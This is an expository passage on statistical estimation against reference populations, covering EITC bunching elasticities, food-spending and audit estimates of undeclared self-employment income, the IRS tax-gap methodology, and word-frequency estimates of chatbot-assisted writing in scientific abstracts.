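For about 15 million new parents, Chetty and colleagues calculated the credit that each household's wages would have earned under the schedule for a single parent of one child. Using the same schedule before and after the birth meant that only a change in wages could change the result. From the year before the birth to the year of the birth, Chetty and colleagues found that this calculated credit rose by $32.90 on average in the country as a whole but fell by $15.40 in the lowest-knowledge tenth of areas. The estimated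 effect of the incentive is the difference:

$$32.90-(-15.40)=\$48.30,$$

or about 5% of the average credit calculated for the year before the birth. A simple comparison of wages before and after the birth would have missed about a third of it.

In the four years before the birth, wages had followed similar paths in high- and low-knowledge areas. The effect also remained when Chetty and colleagues compared only births in the same area in different years, as knowledge spread, so permanent differences between places can't explain it. They then repeated the analysis for third children, whose birth didn't change the credit in those years. Each additional percentage point of local bunching went with a credit increase of $19.40 for a first child, but a small decrease of $1.89 for a third.

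Converting $48.30 into an elasticity takes two steps. About 10.8% of these parents were self-employed, and Chetty and colleagues assume that their wages did not respond, so the effect per employee is 48.30/0.892, or $54.10. They then find the elasticity $e$ that would produce an increase of this size:

$$0.178\times0.34\times(1.34^{e}-1)\times5{,}725\;+\;0.234\times0.16\times(1-0.84^{e})\times23{,}217.$$

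The first part covers the 17.8% of employees in the rising range of the schedule, who earn $5,725 on average and gain 34 cents of credit for each extra dollar they earn. The second part covers the 23.4% in the falling range, who earn $23,217 on average and increase their credit by earning less. With $e=0.21$, the two parts are about $22 and $31, which add up to close to the $54.10 required.

Summaries of the study usually give an elasticity of 0.21 on average and 0.58 in high-knowledge areas. The abstract of the February 2013 working paper gives these figures for the rising part of the schedule, but the paper's table gives 0.31 and 0.84 for that part, and 0.21 and 0.55 for the whole schedule. On any of these figures, people in the best-informed areas responded more than twice as strongly as the average.

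Including self-employment income raises the average elasticity from 0.21 to 0.36, and from 0.55 to 1.06 in the best-informed areas. Most of the additional response is probably gaming, since most of the self-employed spike came from misreporting, according to random audits. The response in wages reflects real changes in behavior. In the best-informed areas, about 70% of it came from people on the rising part of the schedule who earned more, consistent with the credit's aim of rewarding work. The remaining 30% came from people on the falling part who earned less, which the government did not want.

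These estimates are probably too low. Even the lowest-knowledge areas, which serve as the baseline, had a little bunching, so some people there must have known the schedule. Bunching nationwide almost tripled between 1996 and 2009. If knowledge kept spreading, anyone repeating the study with later records would have fewer uninformed areas to use as a baseline.

### The same spike from different responses

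Chetty and colleagues used the spike only to rank areas by knowledge of the credit. Calculating an elasticity from its size, as in the example of the 3,900 people, has a more serious problem. The calculation assumed that, without the kink, 1,000 people per bin would have had incomes just above $10,000. Nobody can check this, because those people have moved to the kink and people with higher incomes have moved down into the range they left.

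Other assumptions fit the same 3,900 people equally well.

| Without the kink, people per $500 just above $10,000 | Range the 900 came from | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $225 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | $450 | 0.43 |
| 500 | $900 | 0.85 |
| 1,000, with 900 more at exactly $10,000 | none | 0 |

The last row is quite plausible, because people like to report round numbers such as $10,000. A spike can come from a strong response among few people, a weak response among many, or an underlying distribution that was already lumpy.

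Blomquist and Newey proved in 2017 that a single kink cannot identify the elasticity without restricting the shape of the underlying distribution. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, explain that for any elasticity, some distribution would produce exactly the observed incomes, so more data doesn't help. Even if the distribution can't have lumps or sudden changes, Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, shows how to construct two populations with different elasticities but identical observed incomes at the kink and on either side of it.

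A notch, where the total tax jumps, is more informative than a kink. If earning $10,001 instead of $10,000 triggers a $500 charge, nobody in the standard model chooses an income just above $10,000. This leaves an empty range, which a kink does not, and the width of that range shows how strongly people respond.

The objection leaves the size of the response uncertain, but it is much weaker against the claim that people respond at all. In the EITC records, the spike moves with the number of children and nearly disappears in areas where people know little about the credit. A naturally lumpy distribution would not explain either pattern.

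### Bounds instead of a single number

Bertanha and colleagues suggest limiting how steeply the underlying distribution can rise or fall, then reporting every elasticity consistent with that limit. In the example, suppose there are 2 people per dollar of income on each side of the hidden range, and this density can change by at most 10% of its usual level for every $100. The density inside the range could rise to a peak in the middle, in which case a shorter range would hold the 900 people, or dip in the middle, in which case they would need a longer one. If $w$ is the width of the range in dollars and $m$ is the maximum slope, the two extremes satisfy

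$$2w+\frac{m w^2}{4}=900 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2w-\frac{m w^2}{4}=900.$$

A change of 10% per $100 means $m=0.002$. The range is then between $408 and $517 wide, and the elasticity is between 0.39 and 0.49. Allowing a change of 20% per $100 widens the bounds on the elasticity to 0.36 and 0.65. Above about 22%, the elasticity has no upper limit, because the density could fall to zero in the middle of the range and stay there for any distance.

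These bounds make the assumption explicit, but the researcher still has to choose the maximum slope. They also rule out a natural spike at $10,000 by assumption, so any bunching gives an elasticity above zero.

The choice of method makes a practical difference for the EITC. For self-employed married people, Saez's original method, which assumes that the hidden part of the distribution is a straight line, gives an elasticity of 0.77. With a conservative limit on the slope, Bertanha and colleagues could establish only that the elasticity was at least 0.48. A statistical model that also used taxpayers' characteristics gave 0.55. In one standard calculation, the best top tax rate would be 37% with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% with one of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, however, the methods gave similar estimates.

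### Borrowing the missing shape

Incomes from another year or place may show the part of the distribution that can't be observed while the credit exists. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, uses incomes from before 1975, when the EITC began, to judge what the distribution might have looked like without it.

Goff uses the old distribution to test a general restriction on shape, which rules out sharp lumps and deep gaps without specifying an exact curve. He doesn't copy the old distribution directly because incomes change over time. If the restriction holds in the old data, and the old and new distributions match closely after stretching and shifting one of them, it is reasonable to apply the restriction to the hidden range too. But the match can be checked only outside that range, so one still has to assume that it continues inside.

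In 27 published studies of bunching, Goff found that this restriction usually held. The exceptions were a substantial minority, mostly in studies of something other than money, and many were small. A weaker assumption, that the number of people falls as income rises, gives only a minimum for the elasticity. In the example, if there are at most 1,000 people per bin above $10,000, the 900 people must have come from a range of at least $450, so the elasticity is at least 0.43.

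Lu and colleagues studied a Chinese health insurance program that stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's eligible spending for the year reached a cap, which was 600 yuan in 2011 and 800 in 2012. To estimate the shape of the spending distribution without that cap, they used a parallel program for urban employees. Its caps were much higher, so its members had no reason to cluster at either amount. They allowed the two groups' distributions to differ in level and slope, but assumed they would otherwise have had the same shape near the cap.

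They estimated that the patients who cut back most to stay at the cap would otherwise have spent 174 yuan more, about 18% of their spending. As a check, they looked for a response at 600 yuan in 2012, after the cap moved, and found one of only 1 yuan. If 600 yuan had simply been a common amount to spend, the cluster should have stayed there.

Misreporting probably did not cause this bunching, because health care providers filed the claims. Patients got less care, and those who would have spent well beyond the cap made an estimated 6.7 outpatient visits a year instead of 15.7. A spike at a threshold can therefore reflect a large change in behavior without any false reports.

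A borrowed distribution has the usual problems of a reference population. Incomes from before 1975 may differ for reasons unrelated to the credit, and urban employees may have different medical needs. But researchers can look for such differences away from the threshold, which they can't do with an assumed shape.

### When the confidence interval fails

Even with a good guess at the shape, the usual margin of error can be badly wrong when few people respond. In October 2026, Huang simulated populations with a true elasticity of 0.6 and calculated conventional 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. They contained it only 85% to 87% of the time when the expected number of responders in a sample was two, and only 17% to 19% of the time when it was 0.2.

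The reason is simple. If nobody in the sample happens to be at the kink, the estimated elasticity is zero. The formula also estimates the margin of error as zero, so the interval shrinks to a single wrong value. With 0.2 responders expected, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-e^{-0.2}\approx 18\%$$

(here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the elasticity). This is almost exactly how often the interval succeeds.

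Huang's alternative uses exact probabilities for small counts and adds an allowance for the unknown shape of the distribution. Its intervals contained the true elasticity at least 99.5% of the time in the main simulations, but they were often too wide to be useful. Huang allowed elasticities from 0.1 to 2, a range of 1.9. The average interval was about 1.8 wide with two responders expected, and still about 0.4 wide with roughly 700 expected in a sample of 20,000. The researcher also has to decide in advance how smooth the distribution is, because they can't observe this inside the hidden range.

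A larger change in the tax rate would produce more responders, but not necessarily a better estimate. People would also move from farther away, so the hidden range would be longer and its shape would matter more. A smaller change would keep the hidden range short but produce few responders.

The 900 extra people in the worked example are enough to avoid the failure with small counts, but a large spike is not always informative. In another of Huang's simulations, 10% of 5,000 people reported the threshold amount regardless of the tax. The spike contained about 527 people on average, but only about 27 of them had responded to the incentive. Although the simulation treated the 10% as known, Huang's intervals covered more than 90% of the permitted range. With real tax returns, a researcher would also have to estimate how many people report a round number out of habit.

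## Undeclared income: the self-employed compared with employees

Bunching at kinks reveals only part of undeclared income, because most people who hide income have no reason to aim for one particular figure. For example, a self-employed plumber who earns $60,000 and reports $40,000 doesn't add to the cluster at any kink. To estimate what bunching misses, economists compare what people report with what they spend.

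Pissarides and Weber (1989), in *An expenditure-based estimate of Britain's black economy*, devised the best-known method. Their reference population is employees, whose employers tell the tax authority how much they pay them. The self-employed mostly report their own income, and often nobody else confirms it. But hidden income still buys food, and people have little reason to lie to a survey about their groceries. If self-employed households eat as well as employees with much higher reported incomes, they probably earn more than they report. (Food spending plays the same part here as deaths did in the study of false diagnoses.)

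### From food to income

The method starts with a regression:

$$\ln C=\alpha+\beta\ln Y'+\gamma D+\text{controls}+\text{error}.$$

Here $C$ is a household's food spending and $Y'$ is its reported income. $D$ is 1 for self-employed households and 0 for employees, and the controls include age and the number of children. The slope $\beta$ is roughly the percentage by which food spending rises when income rises by 1%. The term $\gamma$ measures how much more the self-employed spend on food than employees with the same reported income.

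Now suppose that both groups would spend the same on food if they had the same true income $Y$, and that the true income of the self-employed is $k$ times what they report. Then $\ln Y=\ln k+\ln Y'$, and their food spending is

$$\ln C=\alpha+\beta\ln Y=\alpha+\beta\ln Y'+\beta\ln k.$$

Employees report accurately, so for them $k=1$ and the last term disappears. For the self-employed, the last term is exactly what the regression picks up as $\gamma$. So $\gamma=\beta\ln k$, and

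$$k=\exp\left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.12 and $\beta$ is 0.3, then $k=e^{0.4}\approx1.49$. Self-employed households spend about 13% more on food than employees who report the same income. Food spending rises slowly with income, so it would take about 49% more income to explain the difference. A self-employed household that reports $40,000 would have a true income of nearly $60,000 and would be hiding 33% of that income.

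The result depends heavily on the slope. With $\beta=0.2$, the same 0.12 would give a factor of 1.82. Random errors in reported income make the slope look flatter than it is, so researchers usually replace each household's reported income with a prediction from other information, such as education. Kukk, Paulus and Staehr (2019), in *Cheating in Europe*, did this for 14 EU countries and found slopes from 0.37 to 0.70.

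Pissarides and Weber used a 1982 British survey to estimate that true self-employment income was 1.55 times reported income. By that estimate, the self-employed hid about 35% of what they earned, an amount equal to about 5.5% of GDP.

### Other explanations for the same food spending

The method assumes that the two groups have the same taste for food, that employees report their income accurately, and that the year's income is equally typical for both groups. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the regression can still give 0.12 and 0.3, but the true share of hidden income will not be 33%.

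| Situation | Share of income the self-employed really hide |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 33% |
| The self-employed spend 5% more on food at the same true income | 21% |
| Employees hide 10% of their own income | 40% |
| The self-employed are having a year 10% below their normal income | 26% |

A small difference in tastes matters because the formula divides it by the slope. The direction of the error is hard to guess. People who run a business might buy more ready meals because they work long hours, or they might spend less because they save for bad months. Farmers eat food they have grown, which makes them look more honest than they are. Kukk and colleagues kept farmers in their data anyway, because leaving them out would have shrunk some already small national samples.

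One way to test whether the self-employed simply like food more than employees do is to look at other spending too. Lyssiotou, Pashardes and Stengos did this for Britain in 2004 with six types of expenditure, and according to Kukk and colleagues this gave a higher estimate of hidden income than food alone. So a liking for food probably doesn't explain the British results, although the self-employed could still differ from employees in how much they save.

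The estimate also depends on who counts as self-employed. Kukk and Staehr tried several definitions on the same Estonian survey in 2017. They estimated that self-employed households hid 28% of their income when the definition required the head of the household to report being self-employed, 43% when it required the household to have business income, and 53% to 56% when it required both. These differences are larger than those between many countries.

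### Good years and bad years

People tend to buy food according to what they normally earn, and business income varies a lot from year to year. A shopkeeper who has a bad year may honestly report a low income and keep eating as usual by drawing on savings. In the survey, this household looks just like one that hides income.

Pissarides and Weber allowed for this by assuming that good and bad years average out in both groups, but that incomes vary more among the self-employed. A few very good years can raise an average a lot, so in any one year the typical self-employed household is below its normal income. This makes $\exp(\gamma/\beta)$ too high. Differences in how much people hide make it too low, because the regression estimates the typical factor, which is lower than the average if most people hide a little and some hide a great deal.

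The survey shows how much more the reported incomes of the self-employed vary, but not which of the two causes is responsible. If $d$ is the extra variance of their log incomes, the average factor lies between

$$\exp\left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}-\frac{d}{2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\exp\left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}+\frac{d}{2}\right).$$

The lower figure applies if all the extra variance comes from good and bad years, and the upper figure applies if it all comes from differences in how much people hide. In the example, an extra variance of 0.2 would give a range of 1.35 to 1.65, so the self-employed would be hiding between 26% and 39% of their income.

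The 1.55 figure is a rough average of the midpoints of two such ranges, one for white-collar workers and one for blue-collar workers. In *An Expenditure Based Estimate of Britain's Black Economy Revisited*, Wangen (2005) calls this procedure somewhat arbitrary and identifies a mistake in how Pissarides and Weber derived the limits. Correcting it makes little difference. If how much income people hide is unrelated to whether they are having a good year, the range for white-collar workers changes from 1.28–1.54 to 1.28–1.65, and the range for blue-collar workers from 1.51–1.64 to 1.51–1.75.

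Wangen then derived limits from the food equation alone, and these are far wider. They run from 1.02 to 12.89 for white-collar workers and from 0.81 to 13.85 for blue-collar workers. They are wide because households with similar incomes spend very different amounts on food, and the calculation divides this variance by the square of the slope. For white-collar workers the slope was 0.27, so this multiplies the variance by about 14.

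The middle of the wide ranges, on Wangen's preferred calculation, is a factor of about 3.5. Wangen concedes that this seems high but argues that it implies a plausible black economy of 12.4% of GDP, since other British estimates ran from 7.2% to 13.2%. This argument contains a slip. Wangen scaled the original 5.5% in proportion to the whole factor, but hidden income is proportional to the factor minus one. If 0.55 times reported income is 5.5% of GDP, reported income is 10% of GDP, and a factor of 3.5 would mean hidden income of

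$$(3.5-1)\times10\%=25\%\text{ of GDP}.$$

That is well above the other estimates, so there is little reason to prefer 3.5. The wide ranges contain the narrow ones, so the two don't contradict each other. The best summary of the British data is the corrected narrow ranges, which together run from about 1.3 to 1.75, rather than 1.55 alone.

Following the same households for several years is a better solution, because researchers can then estimate each household's normal income. Kim, Gibson and Chung (2009), in *Using Panel Data to Exactly Estimate Income Under-Reporting by the Self Employed*, did this and got a single figure for each country instead of a range. They estimated that self-employed households hid 38% of their income in Korea and 47% in Russia. But Kukk and colleagues list 29% for Korea and 28% for Russia from the version published in 2017. The Russian estimate fell by 19 percentage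 points between versions, so the single figure still depends a great deal on other choices.

### When employees hide income too

As in the ranking of insurers, the comparison measures only differences between the two groups. If everyone hid a third of their income, the estimate of undeclared income would be zero.

This may be part of the reason for some surprisingly low estimates in Kukk and colleagues' study. They found that the self-employed hid about 35% of their income in Latvia and 30% in Ireland, but only 14% in Greece, 11% in Portugal and 9% in Bulgaria. (The Portuguese and Bulgarian figures could easily be zero, and the Bulgarian sample had only 54 self-employed households.)

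Dybka, Karska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the underreporting of income across households in Bulgaria*, again studied Bulgaria, using a survey matched to tax records to estimate underreporting by both private-sector employees and the self-employed. Between 2017 and 2021, excluding 2020, undeclared labor income averaged 6.37% of GDP. Private-sector employees accounted for 5.36 percentage points of this and the self-employed for 1.01. There are many more employees, so these totals don't show that a typical employee hides more than a typical self-employed person. Still, Bulgarian employees as a whole are a poor reference population, and comparing the self-employed with them would miss most of the undeclared income.

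Employees can hide wages even when their employer reports them to the tax authority, usually with the employer's help. A firm can declare part of a worker's pay and hand over the rest in cash, known as envelope wages. The worker saves income tax and the firm saves payroll tax. Third-party reporting is therefore a good reason to trust a reference population only if the third party doesn't gain from a false report, or would find it hard to keep one secret.

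Lopez-Luzuriaga, Calijuri and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting envelope wages with e-billing information*, tested this in Ecuador. They used public-sector employees as the reference, since a government department has no reason to help its staff evade tax. They measured spending from electronic invoices filed by sellers and matched the invoices to tax records, so they didn't have to rely on survey respondents' memory or honesty.

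Private-sector employees hid about 8% of their income relative to public-sector employees. Judging by food spending, the figure was about 25% in small firms and 12% in medium-sized ones, and the gap disappeared in larger firms. This pattern fits envelope wages, because an owner with three workers can arrange them more easily and secretly than a company with a payroll department. A difference in tastes between public and private employees would not obviously depend on firm size. Survey data suggested that, if anything, public employees spend more at the same income, so the true figure may be higher than 8%.

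Public-sector employees are also an imperfect reference, because they may have steadier incomes and save less. But reported wages are more likely to be accurate when the employer loses from evasion than when it benefits.

### Lying to the survey or to the tax office

Many of these studies rely on income reported in surveys. Pissarides and Weber argued that people would understate their income in a survey only if they had also understated it to the tax authority and feared that the two might share information. But someone may hide less from an interviewer than from the tax office. Suppose the plumber who earns $60,000 and declares $40,000 reports $50,000 in a survey. A study using the survey would find only 17% of the income missing, although the plumber hid 33% from the tax office.

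*Does Measurement Error Bias Survey Based Estimates of Income Under Reporting* compares estimates of hidden income in New Zealand based on survey incomes with estimates based on tax register incomes, using the same kind of survey data on spending for both. The estimates are much lower with survey incomes, partly because of random error in the survey answers but mainly because the self-employed report lower incomes to the register than in the survey. A similar 2015 study of Estonia by Paulus estimated that the self-employed hid 20% to 44% of their income based on survey incomes, and 48% to 71% based on tax register incomes.

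Both studies suggest that survey-based estimates understate tax evasion. For Britain in 1982, this error would work in the opposite direction to any error from a special taste for food, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Random audits

A tax audit can check a return against receipts and bank statements without any assumption about grocery spending. Ordinary audits give a biased estimate of evasion in the whole population because tax authorities choose returns that look suspicious, but random audits avoid this bias.

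Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority. Auditors thoroughly examined the tax returns of a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. Evasion was close to zero for income reported by a third party but substantial for income that people reported themselves. The audits therefore support using employees as a reference in Denmark, but they do not show that this would be safe in a country where envelope wages are common.

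The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The audits found the same contrast as in Denmark, with taxpayers misreporting about 1% of income where third parties reported most of it and about 55% where third parties reported little or none.

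The 55% audit figure is reasonably consistent with the lower estimates from food spending. Hurst and colleagues found in 2014 that self-employed American households hid 25% to 29% of their income. Their figure covers everything a household earns, including a spouse's wages, while the 55% covers only income that nobody else reports. If such income made up half of a household's true total, hiding 55% of it would mean hiding about 27% of the total. The comparison is inexact because the audit figure also covers farms and rental property.

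Audits also show errors in both directions. In 2014 and 2015, about 21.5 million taxpayers a year reported income from a business they owned alone. Auditors found that 65% of them had reported too little, by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of $3,500. The net amount missing per taxpayer was

$$0.65\times13{,}500-0.075\times3{,}500\approx\$8{,}500.$$

Carelessness presumably explains some overpayments and some underpayments, but if it were the only cause, one would expect more people to overpay. Even with a full audit, the IRS can't reliably separate deliberate evasion from confusion about the rules, so the audits measure how far errors skew toward underpayment better than they measure intent.

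### What auditors miss

The IRS assumes that its examiners overlook a lot of undeclared income, and estimates how much by comparing them with one another. Suppose two examiners each audit 15 similar small businesses, and one finds an average of $6,000 in undeclared income while the other finds $10,000. If the businesses are in fact similar, the first examiner has probably missed about $4,000 per return. The IRS uses a statistical model to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return, and adds the difference between that and what was actually found to its total for undeclared income.

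According to GAO, this adjustment raises the estimated gap due to individuals underreporting income from $145 billion to $278 billion. For sole proprietors, it raises the gap from $34 billion to $80 billion, so more than half of the $80 billion is money that no auditor found.

The best examiner is in effect another reference population, and can make the estimate too high or too low. If this examiner rejects legitimate expenses, the adjustment applies the same mistake to everyone else's audits. If even the best examiner can't trace money through offshore accounts or complicated partnerships, the adjustment leaves that money out. In a trial with returns showing more than $30 million of income, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems than regular examiners did. Problems that only specialists notice would be missing from the estimated tax gap even after the adjustment.

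Having a second examiner repeat some audits would help, but IRS officials say they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. GAO recommended at least checking whether an examiner's experience explains how much they miss. It also found that the examiners' managers were unfamiliar with the adjustment, so they could hardly have used it to improve training.

The audits also cover far fewer returns than they used to. The IRS examined about 45,000 returns for 2001 and about 14,000 for 2015, but now plans on about 4,000 a year. Other things being equal, the drop from 45,000 to 4,000 makes the margin of error more than three times as wide. It also means that fewer examiners audit enough similar returns, about 15 each, for the adjustment. The number of audited returns that claim the earned income tax credit has fallen from over 2,500 to under 500.

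To get more from the smaller sample, the IRS now uses AI models to help choose the returns. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns in a way that gave every taxpayer some chance of selection, and another 2,500 for which the models predicted a large change in tax. Audits of the second group should uncover more unpaid tax on average, but the group can't represent ordinary taxpayers without further assumptions, because the IRS chose those returns for their large predicted changes.

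Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest projection of the tax gap, $696 billion for 2022, relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS adjusted the audit results for changes in what people earn and file. An update due in fall 2025 has been delayed. Until the IRS uses newer audits, the projection can show how the tax gap grows with the economy, but not whether taxpayers have become more or less honest since 2016.

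## Scientific abstracts: estimating AI use against writing from before chatbots

Like the projected tax gap, estimates of how much scientists use AI to write rely on an aging baseline. Their reference population is the fixed set of papers published before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

This case concerns the use of a tool rather than gaming. A scientist who polishes a paper with a chatbot may well improve it, and isn't rewarded for using telltale words such as "delve". But the statistical problem is the same as with the insurance clerks. It is often impossible to tell whether AI helped to write a particular text, and detection programs tend to misjudge people writing in a second language, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The AI-assisted share of a large collection is easier to estimate, because chatbots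 use some words much more often than people do.

### A mixture of two vocabularies

Liang's group introduced its method for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) and then applied it to papers. It treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI text. If $a$ is the AI share, then for any word

$$\text{observed frequency}=(1-a)\times\text{human frequency}+a\times\text{AI frequency}.$$

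Suppose a word appears in 0.2% of human texts, 2.2% of AI texts and 0.5% of the texts under study. Then

$$a=\frac{0.5-0.2}{2.2-0.2}=15\%.$$

One word would give a noisy estimate, so Liang and colleagues use the whole vocabulary. For each sentence $X_i$, they calculate how probable its combination of words would be in human writing, $P(X_i)$, and in AI writing, $Q(X_i)$. They then choose the value of $a$ that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximizes

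$$\sum_i \log\big[(1-a)\,P(X_i)+a\,Q(X_i)\big].$$

Most sentences fit both kinds of writing about equally well, but small differences add up over thousands of sentences.

The human frequencies come from papers written in 2020. For the AI frequencies, Liang and colleagues had a language model outline human paragraphs and then expand the outlines into full paragraphs. The two versions had nearly the same content, so they differed mostly in style.

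The researchers tested the method by mixing AI text into papers from January to November 2022, in known shares from 0 to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then estimated the share of AI-modified sentences in real abstracts.

| Abstracts | November 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% |
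| Nature journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the first column should be close to zero and mostly shows the method's false positives. These false positives matter little for computer science but amount to about a third of the 2024 figure for mathematics. The estimates cover substantial rewriting, since having a chatbot proofread the abstracts raised them by only about 1 point.

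A word's frequency in AI text is harder to estimate than its frequency in human text, because nobody knows which models scientists use or what they ask for. If real AI-assisted texts contained the word in the example 1.2% of the time instead of 2.2%, the AI share would be 30%, not 15%. Two studies that generated their own AI text estimated the share in computer science abstracts in early 2024 at 18% and 35%. The test on known mixtures couldn't reveal this error if its AI text was generated the same way as the reference text.

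The human frequency may also be wrong for a particular group. If authors in some country had always used the word in 0.3% of their texts, the formula would give an estimate of 5% AI use there even before chatbots existed. To measure this bias, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates each group's share twice, once with a pooled baseline and once with a baseline for that country and field. It also makes both estimates for 2021, when the true share is zero.

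### Counting surplus words

A second method needs no AI text at all. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They analyzed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and predicted how many abstracts in 2024 would have contained each word if earlier trends had continued. With $p$ as the share of abstracts containing the word, the prediction is

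$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0).$$

A word that rose from 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 to 4.2% in 2022 should reach 4.6% in 2024. If a word's share was falling, the formula holds it at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimated surplus small.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing the more common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so at least 5.2% of abstracts were probably written with a chatbot's help. The true share could be much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "potential" and others would have contained it anyway.

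Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises the lower bound. A list of ten common words gave a surplus of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate list of 291 rare words gave 13.6. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. The bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China and South Korea. Part of this difference may be because native speakers notice and delete a chatbot's odd word choices.

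In a follow-up, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to turn the lower bound into an estimate. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

$$a=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{human}}{\text{AI}-\text{human}}\;\geq\;\frac{\text{observed}-\text{human}}{1-\text{human}},$$

because no word can appear in more than 100% of AI-assisted texts. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. The surplus is 17 points, but the share of AI-assisted abstracts must be at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the list of words is long enough that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one, the bound should be close to the true share.

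Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and got much higher figures. They estimated that AI had assisted with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025. For full papers, where one AI-assisted paragraph may be enough to count, their estimate reached 89% in December 2025.

But a long list makes the estimate more sensitive to drift. In their comparison of countries, 83% of full papers in 2022 contained a word from the list, and 95% did in 2025. If human writing alone would have reached 84% by then, the estimated AI share is 11/16, or 69%, which is close to the 68% they report. At 89%, the share is 6/11, or 55%. They tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 points, but the simulation supplied the correct human frequencies, so it didn't test for drift.

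### Four ways the baseline can move

Human writing since 2022 may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new research topics. People may also have picked up words from chatbots. AI-assisted writing may have changed too, because authors delete telltale words or because newer models produce different text.

Suppose AI assists with half of all abstracts, and a researcher believes, from older texts, that 30% of human abstracts and 80% of AI-assisted ones contain a word from some list.

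| Change since the reference texts | Human abstracts with a listed word | AI-assisted abstracts with one | Observed | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| People use the words more | 36% | 80% | 58% | 56% |
| Authors delete them, or new models avoid them | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Both | 36% | 60% | 48% | 36% |

New topics and changes in formatting can also make words suddenly more common. During the pandemic, words such as "lockdown" rose as suddenly as "delves" did later, so Kobak and colleagues separated words about a paper's content from words of style and used only the style words to measure AI use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026), a study of 398,296 abstracts, found that the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared to be 33 times as common as predicted in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals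 had introduced section headings.

One can measure ordinary drift by treating a year before ChatGPT as the year under study, since any surplus must then be an error. When Lee predicted one year ahead from two earlier years, the largest surplus for any style word was 0.9 to 1.4 points, but it rose to 6.3 points when predicting four years ahead. Counting only words at least 1.5 times as common as predicted reduced the four-year error to 2.2 points.

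The real surplus has grown faster than the error. Under the stricter rule, Lee's lower bound for AI use in Korean abstracts was 0.1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 16.1% in the first eight months of 2026. The lower bound from lists of words was 33.0% in 2026, with an error of at most 2.9 points. Lee chose the words from one half of the journals and measured them in the other, to avoid exaggerating the result by picking words that had risen by chance.

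New topics probably don't explain most of this. The English abstracts of the same articles began to change in 2023, over a year before the Korean ones, whereas a new topic would presumably have affected both at once. Comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal still left a surplus of 34.1 points. But a narrower list, limited to words that three language models all classed as style, left only 14.7 points. Some of that drop is expected, since a shorter list catches fewer AI-assisted abstracts.

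Placebo years can't show whether drift has sped up since 2022. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a study of more than 600,000 preprint abstracts, found shifts in the rate and direction of drift that coincide with the arrival of chatbots, but it can't rule out other causes, such as better translation tools. If any of those causes changed human writing, extending a straight line from earlier years gives the wrong baseline.

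When people pick up chatbot words in their own writing, they cause a form of baseline contamination. It makes estimates of AI use too high, because the baseline is fixed in the past and new human habits add to the surplus over it. The copying of private insurers' coding habits has the opposite effect, hiding part of the gap MedPAC measures.

The best evidence comes from speech, because people can't easily have a chatbot polish it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) analyzed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts and found a moderate increase after 2022 in words that chatbots overuse, but no clear change in their synonyms. Kobak and colleagues hypothesize that the effect on papers is much smaller and slower than that of direct AI use.

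The way words cluster within papers gives some support to their view. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" appearing in the same paper rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. If people were picking up words one at a time, the words should be scattered across papers. Lee found a similar pattern in Korean. In 2026, a plain verb meaning "take a look at" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained a chatbot word and 12.7% of those that didn't, while in 2019 there was almost no difference. Chatbots rewriting whole abstracts would produce this pattern but, as Lee admits, so would authors who had absorbed the whole style.

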